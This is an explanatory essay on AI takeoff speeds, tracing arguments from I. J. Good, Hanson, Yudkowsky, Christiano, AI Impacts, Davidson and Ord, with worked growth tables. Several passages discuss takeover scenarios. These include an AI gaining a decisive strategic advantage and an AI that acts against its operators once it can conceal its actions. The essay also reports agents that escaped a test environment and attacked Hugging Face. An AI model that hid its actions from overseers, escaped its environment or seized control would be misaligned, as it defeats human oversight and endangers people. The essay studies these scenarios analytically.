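# Sudden or gradual: will the arrival of superhuman AI be a single decisive moment?

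## What do "sudden", "gradual" and "hinge" mean here?

Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about how it would arrive, and company heads have recently joined them. Some picture a single decisive moment, after which the machines or their owners are in control. Others picture many years of steps that each look ordinary but add up to something strange. Much of the disagreement is about words, because people use "sudden" to mean that there is a jump, that the change happens quickly, or that nobody can undo it afterwards.

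Today's AI models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney explain that developers train the network on vast amounts of data and then freeze it, so it has stopped learning by the time a customer uses it. Human-level AI, which the industry usually calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across roughly the whole range of intellectual work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it.

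### Good's argument

The suspicion that this period might be short predates most of the technology. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The version that lasted came from the statistician I. J. Good. In a chapter of *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that many times as much money would probably produce one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and that a little more would produce a baby Newton. Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and far more economical machine, at which point science would develop explosively.

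Three years later, Good (1965) summarized this briefly in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The paper opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That did not happen, which is a reason to be less confident about predicted dates.

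Good's argument establishes a loop but not its pace. If each machine takes ten years to design its successor, ten rounds take a century, and the people living through them would probably see ordinary progress. If each round takes a week, ten rounds fit into a summer. The premises also don't guarantee that the tenth improvement is as easy to find as the first, so Good's word "unquestionably" was too strong.

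The modern name for the loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes to the research that builds better AI, with or without human help. Riemer and Peter object that a frozen network cannot make itself smarter. That is a fair description of a single model, but Good's machine designs another machine rather than rewriting itself, and a frozen model can help with that. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a more modest claim in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He granted that AI tools that help people build better AI are different from a system that updates its own code autonomously, but called the present arrangement a "larval version" of the loop.

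Good's argument has another gap, because it starts from a machine already far beyond any human and doesn't consider how weaker machines would affect the pace of research before then. The forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats this kind of argument as giving a sufficient condition for very rapid growth, and places the main disagreement in the period between now and when that condition is met. This seems right, since two people can accept Good's whole argument and still disagree about whether the world will have warning.

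### Smoothness, speed and decisiveness

The same essay distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, two possibilities that people often confuse. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Smoothness depends on whether the trend has such jumps, while speed depends on how much calendar time passes.

Growth can be both smooth and very fast. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every month grows by about 2.3% every day, so no day stands out. Anyone who knew the last two months' figures could work out this month's. The quantity reaches 4,096 after one year and nearly 17 million after two.

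Another quantity might grow by 1% a year for a century, except for one year in the middle when it jumps tenfold. That jump equals about 230 years of growth at the old rate, so it is clearly a discontinuity. Yet the quantity grows only about 27-fold over the century, while the quantity that doubles every month grows that much in less than five months.

How often people look matters too. Someone who checks the doubling quantity once a year sees 1 and then 4,096, and will swear that it jumped. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* has a real case of this. World economic output over the last 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve, one whose growth rate itself keeps rising, so in one sense it is continuous; on a scale of millennia, though, the industrial revolution comes out of nowhere. A feeling of suddenness is therefore poor evidence of a jump. (The essay also counts an abrupt change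 in the growth *rate* as discontinuous. If a trend switched overnight from doubling every decade to doubling every month, it would qualify, although the quantity itself never leaps.)

The third property is decisiveness, which is how much the change settles for good. Growth rates don't measure it. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to change once it is in place. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) describes one way AI might cause lock-in, a view he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence. In this view, an artificial agent improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve it further, and within perhaps days or weeks becomes more intelligent than the rest of humanity combined. It then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large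 enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else, and its goals, or those of the people who control it, determine the rest of the future.

That story is abrupt, quick and final. It was the best-known story about superintelligence for years, which is probably why so many people still assume the three properties go together. But each one needs its own argument. Evidence that AI scores climb smoothly, for example, is relevant to whether the change will be abrupt, but has little bearing on whether it will be final.

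### Three curves

Even if two people keep these properties separate, they can agree that "it" will be sudden while looking at different curves: what AI can do, how widely people use it, or how much people can still change the outcome. The last depends on who has the power to stop, redirect or reverse what is happening, and whether they know enough to do it.

Capability and use need not change at the same pace. Altman announced in June 2025 that the takeoff had started, but also observed that robots were not walking the streets and that most people were not talking to AI all day. These statements are consistent if the first is about capability and the second about use. A laboratory might train a superhuman model in a few months, while hospitals and courts might spend fifteen years deciding what to let it do.

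The curve for human influence is the hardest to draw because nobody publishes a score for it. Influence could fall years before any model is superhuman, if a country builds moderately capable AI into its power grid, army and benefits office and then cannot remove it. It could also stay high for a while after a superhuman model exists, if the developers keep the model on a few machines and can switch it off. This curve matters more than the other two for deciding what to do, but most public discussion of AI progress leaves it out.

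### Where "hinge" and "crunch time" come from

"Hinge" comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. MacAskill traces the sentence "We live during the hinge of history" to the closing pages of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where Parfit called the next few centuries humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period" and thought that people could get through it by acting wisely. Parfit had made a similar remark in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a 2015 talk in Oxford, he said that if the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation and humans could "blow it".

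Parfit wrote of scientific and technological discoveries in general, and his hinge lasts for centuries. The metaphor is only about decisiveness, so someone can accept it without expecting a jump in anything. MacAskill finds words like "important" and "critical" too vague to assess, so he replaces them with his own measure, influentialness, which is the expected good that a unit of resources does if someone spends it directly at a given time.

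"Crunch time" is an everyday phrase for the rush before a deadline. Bostrom brought it into the AI debate as the title of the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the summary in *Superintelligence 29*, the final post of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom urged people to work on problems where an early answer matters, including AI safety, and to leave timeless questions for later. The post also includes a dissenting view from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared working to stop AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars.

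Writers on AI safety forums adopted the phrase and broadened its meaning. Some have used it for the whole of this century and kept "final crunch time" for the last months or years before the most powerful systems arrive. *Slowing AI*, another forum post, puts it shortly before developers deploy the critical models. By 2026 the phrase could also refer to the present, as in *It's Crunch Time*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In all these uses, crunch time is a concentrated period of important decisions about AI that people can still influence. That influence distinguishes it from takeoff, since a takeoff that nobody could affect would contain no crunch time.

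### The singularity claims of 2026

In mid-2026 three of the best-known people in the AI industry said that the singularity had begun or was close. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, closed a Google event on 19 May by saying humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman told a podcast in July "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added that "this is the moment". His remarks came out shortly after news that OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity".

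Press accounts differed on what he meant by the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez took it to be the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to be the point when the technology can improve itself. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defined it as the point when humankind can no longer keep up with that improvement. The first is a level of capability, the second a feedback loop and the third a limit on human understanding, and they could easily happen decades apart. According to Riemer and Peter, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had combined all three in one definition in 1993.

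The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, complained of this in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "singularity", then tried several definitions himself and found that the world met none of them. Some of his evidence is about use, such as employers who cut staff for AI and then quietly rehired. His point that people can still shut the systems off is about human influence. Only his checklist of ten feats that an AI at the level of the best humans ought to manage is about capability, and by his own count current systems manage two at most.

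Marcus was a little unfair to Hassabis, who had offered a definition. Hours after the event, Hassabis told a reporter that the singularity "means the era that we're in", according to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. In a conversation at Stanford that same week, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he described it as the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected within a few years. He also guessed that it would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time, and called the next few years critical. He therefore had views on both speed and decisiveness. But Marcus was right to call the phrase "safer", because neither an era nor foothills have a clear boundary, and it is hard to imagine what observation would prove Hassabis wrong.

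Altman's position is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2025, that the singularity happens "bit by bit", on a curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is in fact smooth. That description is correct for exponential growth. On any date, a quantity that doubles every month is 4,096 times its level a year earlier and 1/4,096 of its level a year later. Since these ratios never change, nothing about the curve distinguishes July 2026 from any other date. Identifying a single moment requires some other criterion, such as a threshold at which AI does the research without people, or a point of no return.

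In his 2025 essay, Altman claimed that humanity was "past the event horizon", which implies a point of no return. Bostrom, according to The Week, explained that someone falling into a black hole crosses the horizon and is forever cut off from the rest of the universe, while everything seems the same as before. Such a change would be decisive without feeling sudden to the people living through it. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that humanity has crossed such a line, since OpenAI was able to shut the models down, as the industry analyst Brian Jackson pointed out to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Marcus doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment", because intelligence has many dimensions and machines have advanced much further along some than others. If he is right, the date when AI overtakes people will differ from skill to skill.

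## Why do some expect a jump and others a steady climb?

The best-known argument over this question began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) debated it in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They argued again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. MIRI published the posts as a book with the same title (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is the debaters' word for an AI that goes from modest ability to overwhelming power almost at once.

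### Many innovations or one system

Hanson expected AI to arrive roughly the way industry did. As the blogger Scott Alexander summarizes the idea in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), someone invents gears, which help someone else invent the steam engine, which helps others build railways. After some decades the world is different, although nobody can name the day it industrialised. Yudkowsky instead expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

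The two sides disagreed about how large a single step can be and how much of the gain one team can keep. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson attacked the claim that, because an AI can change its own mental architecture, a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement could become able to take over the world within, say, a weekend. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he described the proposed mechanism, in which a small team finds one big innovation in the design of its AI and applies it while both the team and the AI are tiny on a global scale.

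Hanson's objection was statistical. The many products and programs people have already made show how large single innovations tend to be, what they cost, how many people work on them and how much teams borrow from one another. In *How Different AGI Software*, he argued that if the first human-level AI follows the same pattern, many people across many firms will build it, they will share a lot, and no team will be very far ahead. A foom would need a single innovation much larger and more general than past software innovations. Anyone who expects such an innovation therefore has the burden of proof, though the past pattern doesn't prove it impossible.

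Yudkowsky expected a jump. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he described cascades, in which one improvement leads to the next. He guessed that the ancestors of humans became better at modelling other minds, which made them better at modelling their own, and that a series of such improvements produced a brain effectively discontinuous with a chimpanzee's, although the two species share 95% of their genetic material. In *Hard Takeoff*, he predicted a discontinuity once an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do, and said that the ability to rewrite its own code would not be enough.

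A reader replied under *Hard Takeoff* that the code of a working AI would probably be small and already well optimized, and that the mind itself would come from some learning process. This was a good guess about today's neural networks. Better training code can still help, but it is now hard to picture a machine fixing badly written code in its own mind. Hanson's forecast is also dated, because he expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading.

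### A slightly worse machine comes first

Alexander writes that the "gradualist torch" then passed to Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* argues from two premises, without relying on uploads or Hanson's statistics about software teams. The first is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The second is that the slightly worse one would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military capability as the better one. If both are true, the incredibly intelligent AI arrives in a world already in upheaval, and its owner gets no decisive strategic advantage because rivals have something nearly as good.

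The argument for a steady climb relies on competition. If many people want a thing, and a cruder version is easier to make and nearly as useful, somebody will make the cruder version first. Christiano applied this to the usual reasons for expecting a jump. Scaling up a trained model might produce a surprise, but someone will train a worse model first. AI might improve itself, but an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. He granted that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to the pattern. Though he argues for a gradual takeoff, he told Alexander that he gives a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

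The word "slow" has caused confusion. Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous in a running commentary on the essay, published with the conversation that followed (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He objected that the impact comes sooner relative to the date of superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects later relative to the present. He was right that the two sides do not assume the same date for superintelligence. But Christiano had a fair point that people who expect a slow takeoff expect large effects from AI that is not yet superhuman, so they have no reason to relax before superhuman AI appears.

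### The output-doubling test

Christiano also proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. He predicts that output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

A constant growth rate *r* doubles output in *T* years if (1 + *r*)^*T* = 2, so *r* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1. This gives the following rates.

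| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the present pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense might therefore feel fast to someone living through it. It includes four years in which the world economy doubles, growing by an average of 19% a year, nearly seven times the present rate. Growth needn't be steady over those years. Output also doubles if it grows by 5%, 10%, 25% and 39% in successive years, and it could then grow by 100% in the year after.

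The test is also stricter than it looks, because a perfectly smooth curve can fail it. In a simple model from a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post about the test, AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays at 1.

| AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
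|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.012 | |
| 0.037 | 1.037 | 2.4% |
| 0.111 | 1.111 | 7.1% |
| 0.333 | 1.333 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 100% |

If AI output triples every year while human output stays constant, world output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, world output grows from 1.012 to 2 times human output, a rise of 98%, so the four-year doubling just fails to come first. If human output also grows by 3% a year, it does come first. But if AI output grows tenfold every year, world output rises by only 12.5% in the four years before it first doubles in one. AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. The test therefore measures speed and how early AI's contribution becomes large, and failing it does not show that progress is discontinuous.

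Much then depends on how much revenue AI brings in before it becomes superhuman. Another commenter in the same discussion guessed that revenue was in the billions at the time and growing perhaps two- to fourfold a year, which puts the borderline case of tripling in the middle of the range. The commenter thought Christiano's prediction is very likely to come true if revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms everything. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer depends strongly on how investors value AI companies.

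Yudkowsky expects the prediction to fail, for reasons that have little to do with whether technical progress is sudden or gradual. In his main scenario, the economy grows by 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. Before then, he argues, regulators and institutions will keep most of what AI can do out of the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if other steps cause the delay, and an AI that drives well still needs permission to use the roads. World output would therefore stay on trend until some AI could act without permission.

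This is plausible for medicine and cars but less so for software, which firms can adopt without a regulator's approval. It also means a failed test would leave the original question open, because capability might have climbed steadily for years while use lagged behind, or it might have jumped.

### Smooth on which measure?

Yudkowsky's more basic reply is that Christiano's premise about a slightly worse machine can be true and still be useless. He guaranteed that, whatever happens, people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was close to a self-sustaining chain reaction an hour before it reached one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. In both cases the inputs changed gradually, and the result people cared about appeared when those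 inputs crossed a threshold.

Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, but which researchers can measure only vaguely. The year it rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about progress on a benchmark, but the year it rises from 66 to 200, all of society changes. Someone later finds the right scale and plots the growth as an exponential, but that plot wouldn't have helped anyone at the time.

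The threshold can also be in the AI's situation rather than in its abilities. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide 95% of what an action means, it does nothing, because it expects them to catch it. If it can hide everything, it acts. A small gain in the ability to conceal things then produces a complete change in behaviour. Christiano's second premise, that a slightly worse machine has nearly as much impact, would be false here. (The example assumes an AI with hostile aims and a good estimate of its own abilities, and so needs a separate argument about why anyone would end up with such an AI.)

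Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. He argued that it contained only a small amount of innovation relative to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in how well Go programs played.

Both men kept returning to human evolution. As Yudkowsky put it, chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but nothing like 10% of our environmental impact. Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, yet chimpanzees still live in the forest while humans have built nuclear bombs. He also applies the timing to AI. About seven million years of evolution separate chimpanzees and humans, out of perhaps 500 million since the Cambrian period, and the same fraction of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. He rightly calls this comparison very forced.

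Christiano replied that natural selection favored chimpanzees that were good at surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, so easy changes that would have made them much better at technology or at passing on culture could go unused for a long time. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at usefulness and will make any easy change that greatly improves their product. He argued that progress in the thing being optimized is usually gradual, while other features can change abruptly as a side effect.

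Yudkowsky conceded that the curve should look at least somewhat different now that developers are aiming for generality. But natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so he argued that the human case still shows that a modest change to a design can open up a huge range of abilities at once, even if evolution had other aims. He complained that Christiano never worked out what the curve for AI should look like and fell back on smoothness as the default.

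So the disagreement is about whether developers would overlook a simple change with enormous effects. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* argued that such changes very likely existed in animals, and that the question is whether humans should expect to miss the equivalent in AI. Christiano's reply seems right about changes that developers know to look for. It is weaker about ideas that nobody has had yet, because wanting the profits is not enough for a company to make a discovery.

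Yudkowsky's remaining argument was about AI that improves AI. In a 2013 paper he imagined minds that run a million times as fast as a human's and would live through the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in about 21 hours. He asked whether such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. A year and a half divided by a million is 47 seconds, although factories and experiments would not speed up that much. Christiano again answered that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was good at it. Whether the loop then speeds up or fizzles out depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and neither side can settle that by comparing AI to apes or aeroplanes.

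### How common are jumps?

Alexander calls the exchange of such comparisons "reference class tennis". One side says AI resembles the Industrial Revolution, which was slow, and the other says it resembles the atomic bomb, which arrived suddenly. A better approach is to gather many technologies and count how often progress jumped. The research group AI Impacts spent several years doing this and published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, with a substantial update in 2020).

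AI Impacts started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed discontinuously (AI Impacts, 2019). Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers then chose measures for which they could find historical data, such as the amount of cotton a person could gin in a day, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

The researchers measured a jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. In their example, a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. It now stands at 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. They used their judgement to decide which jumps were robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear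 enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

Twenty of the 38 trends contained jumps of more than ten years' progress, 88 in all. Only 14 of those jumps were both large and robust, and they came from ten events.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | size of ships | about 400 |
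| First transatlantic telegraph (1858) | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph (1866) | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing with a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
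| First intercontinental missile | speed of crossing with a military payload | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7 | warmest superconductor | 140 |

Several of these support Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Katja Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright Flyer's top speed of about 30 miles an hour matched the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the record-holding liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record on a single day. Grace adds that a person who watched rocket speeds could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles, so a discontinuity in one measure may not surprise people who follow the underlying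 trends.

The table also shows how much depends on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons raised explosive energy per weight from at most about twice that of TNT to about 4,500 times, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in what explosives achieved for their cost. Yudkowsky's example still mostly holds, because a general who wants to destroy a city with one aircraft cares about weight. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed growth curve. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if they followed a hyperbola, as the Royal Navy's ships roughly did.

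These results give only a rough guide to the odds of a jump in AI. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. But the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. (A smaller bias runs the other way, because they examined some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.) The odds also depend on whether jumps are measured against time or progress. The average trend had about one chance in a thousand of a large and robust jump in any given year, but such jumps made up 14% of all the progress. If AI packs centuries' worth of progress into a few years, the yearly rate will understate the chance of a jump.

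The pattern of jumps gives some support to Christiano's view. Sixteen of the trends measured a product feature, such as a ship's size, that is good to have but isn't the product's main purpose. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came closest to measuring a product's main purpose had two jumps in total, neither of them large. We would expect this if people make steady progress on what they try hard to improve. However, six trends is a small sample, and Grace listed this explanation as a question for later work.

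Only two of the 38 trends were about AI. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which covered just two years. Chess is the better evidence for gradualists, because programs went from weaker than the human world champion to far stronger without a break in the curve. It also shows that steady progress can still leave humans far behind.

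Grace noticed that 15 of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a jump is often the beginning of a faster trend, and progress may not return to its earlier rate for a long time.

### Three changes in the world's growth rate

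Hanson applies similar reasoning to the world economy. He divides its history into growth modes, long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, each followed by a much faster one. The last three changes of mode came with humans, farming and industry. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he compares Yudkowsky's scenario with these changes because it would also be a large, sudden and lasting rise in the economy's growth rate. Hanson accepts that growth could accelerate abruptly, but he doubts that one small team's machine would cause the acceleration and keep the gains.

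Three cases are weak evidence. Suppose all three earlier changes spread through many groups and none let a small group take over the world. If only 37% of all such changes were like that, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing three out of three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The sample is therefore compatible with most such changes letting a small group take over the world. The cases also aren't independent, since industry grew out of a farming society. And the division into modes is partly a choice of description, because a single hyperbola also fits the same record of world output.

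The older data are very thin. In a study for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long, which would break Christiano's pattern on a longer timescale. He found more than one, but none since 3000 BC. Output doubled between about 4000 and 3000 BC without a slower doubling first. A less clear case is around 9000 BC, near the beginning of agriculture, when records are sparse. The doubling in the three centuries after 1300 is only an apparent exception. Output had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200 but then declined, so it had not doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1300, and the later doubling was partly a recovery.

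### Continuous progress that takes three years

AI could improve without jumps and still not give decades of warning, as in a detailed model that Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built in 2023. The model measures AI by effective compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, and nothing in the model makes its ability leap at a particular point.

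The length of the takeoff then depends mainly on how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do 100% of tasks than one that can do 20%, and on how fast effective compute grows in between. Davidson's median for the gap is about 3.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 3,000-fold. His median for growth is about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or 20-fold, per year. Dividing the gap by the growth rate gives 2.7 years, which he rounds to three. A gap of one order of magnitude with growth of two per year would take six months to cross, and a gap of eight with growth of half an order per year would take 16 years.

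Growth is so fast in the model because AI speeds up its own development. Impressive results attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and capable AI does a growing share of the research on software and chips. Davidson also includes factors that slow growth. Some tasks hold up all the others if AI cannot do them, and adding researchers yields less and less if their work must be done in sequence. Explosive growth disappears from the model if these factors are strong enough, but they seem to need to be stronger than economists usually find.

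In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) counts the three years from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could readily do all of them. Popular summaries describe the same period as the time from automating 20% of jobs to automating all of them. Because firms may start using AI well after it becomes capable, an economy could go through Davidson's whole takeoff and still fail Christiano's test.

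His estimates, which assume that human-level AI arrives by 2100, cover a wide range. He gives about a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months, a figure he describes as especially shaky, 25% to less than a year, 50% to less than three years and 80% to less than ten. If he instead measures from when AI can do 20% of the work of AI research to when it can do all of it, the chance of finishing within three years falls from 50% to 30%. AI research is likely to be automated earlier than the rest of the economy, so much of the speed-up has already begun by the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's tasks.

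The model shows that a fast takeoff does not require a discontinuity, but it doesn't rule one out. Researchers at MIRI think someone may find a new kind of AI that works much better than today's neural networks, which would make the arithmetic about compute irrelevant. Davidson's report mostly assumes this won't happen.

Davidson had assumed a "wake-up" around 2034, after which investors would put money into AI much faster. Within months of publication, that date looked much too late, because money was already flowing in after ChatGPT. An earlier wake-up makes the takeoff start sooner without necessarily changing its shape, though it might lengthen the takeoff if companies use up the easy increases in spending before AI reaches the 20% mark. The share of research that AI does has become the more important quantity to follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies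 the term "recursive self-improvement" even to the stage at which humans still do almost all the work. In that sense, recursive self-improvement has already started, and the length of the takeoff depends on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.

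## Could AI that improves AI make progress explode?

Economists usually reduce the loop of AI improving AI to a single equation. Let *A* be some measure of how good AI is. Then

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The left side is the amount *A* gains per year, *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* describes how strongly AI's present ability affects further progress. If *r* is 0, present ability has no effect and *A* rises in a straight line. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly gain, so *A* grows by the same percentage each year, which is exponential growth. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the yearly gain rises but the percentage growth falls. If *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rises too, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time.

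In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses "singular growth" to mean any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. He uses "singularity" only for this mathematical feature, a much narrower meaning than Altman's or Hassabis's.

Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. When *r* is not exactly 1, the solution is *A* = (1 + (1 − *r*)*t*)^(1/(1 − *r*)). For *r* = 0.9 this is (1 + 0.1*t*)^10, and for *r* = 1.1 it is 1/(1 − 0.1*t*)^10, whose denominator reaches zero after ten years.

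| Years | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After one year, the explosive case is only about 10% ahead of the one that is slowing down, and nobody can measure AI ability that precisely. The explosive case also looks ordinary for a long time, because its percentage growth rate doubles only after *A* has risen 1,024-fold, which takes five years. Ord argues more generally that these loops are extremely sensitive to small differences near the border between one behaviour and another, while measurements of AI are rough and noisy. So we can't learn much from early data about whether *r* is slightly above or slightly below 1, even though by year nine *A* is 16 million times higher in the explosive case.

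Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Every exponential in nature eventually flattens, but exponentials are still useful for describing the early part of the curve. The explosive equation could be useful in the same way if it fits for a short time but over a very large range of ability. Something outside the equation must then take over before the date when it predicts an infinite value.

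### Why r might be greater than 1

The exponent *r* comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the model, new technology depends on how many researchers there are and on how much technology people already have:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is how productive each one is. *λ* covers what economists call stepping on toes. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. *β* covers fishing out, people's tendency to find the easy ideas first. The larger *β* is, the faster new ideas become hard to find.

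With a fixed number of human researchers, any positive *β* makes technology's percentage growth rate fall over time. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to a growing number of researchers. But the supply of human researchers grows slowly, and better technology doesn't directly produce more of them.

AI changes this because better AI can mean more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, *C* is the computing power that runs it, and *A* now measures how efficiently the AI uses that power. The amount of research labour is then *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

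d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

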